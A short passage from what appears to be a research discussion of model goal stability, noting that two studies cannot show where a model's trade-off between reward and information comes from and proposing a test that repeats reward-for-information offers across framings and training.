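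Neither study followed a model through training or compared versions with and without an exploration bonus, so they can't show where a tendency came from or whether it lasts. A test of goal stability could offer a model useless information in exchange for different amounts of reward, describe the situation in several ways, and repeat the offers after further training. If the most reward the model would give up stayed about the same throughout, that would be good evidence of a stable trade-off between the two goals. If that amount changed with the persona, a developer who had measured it once would have little idea how much reward the model would give up for information after deployment.
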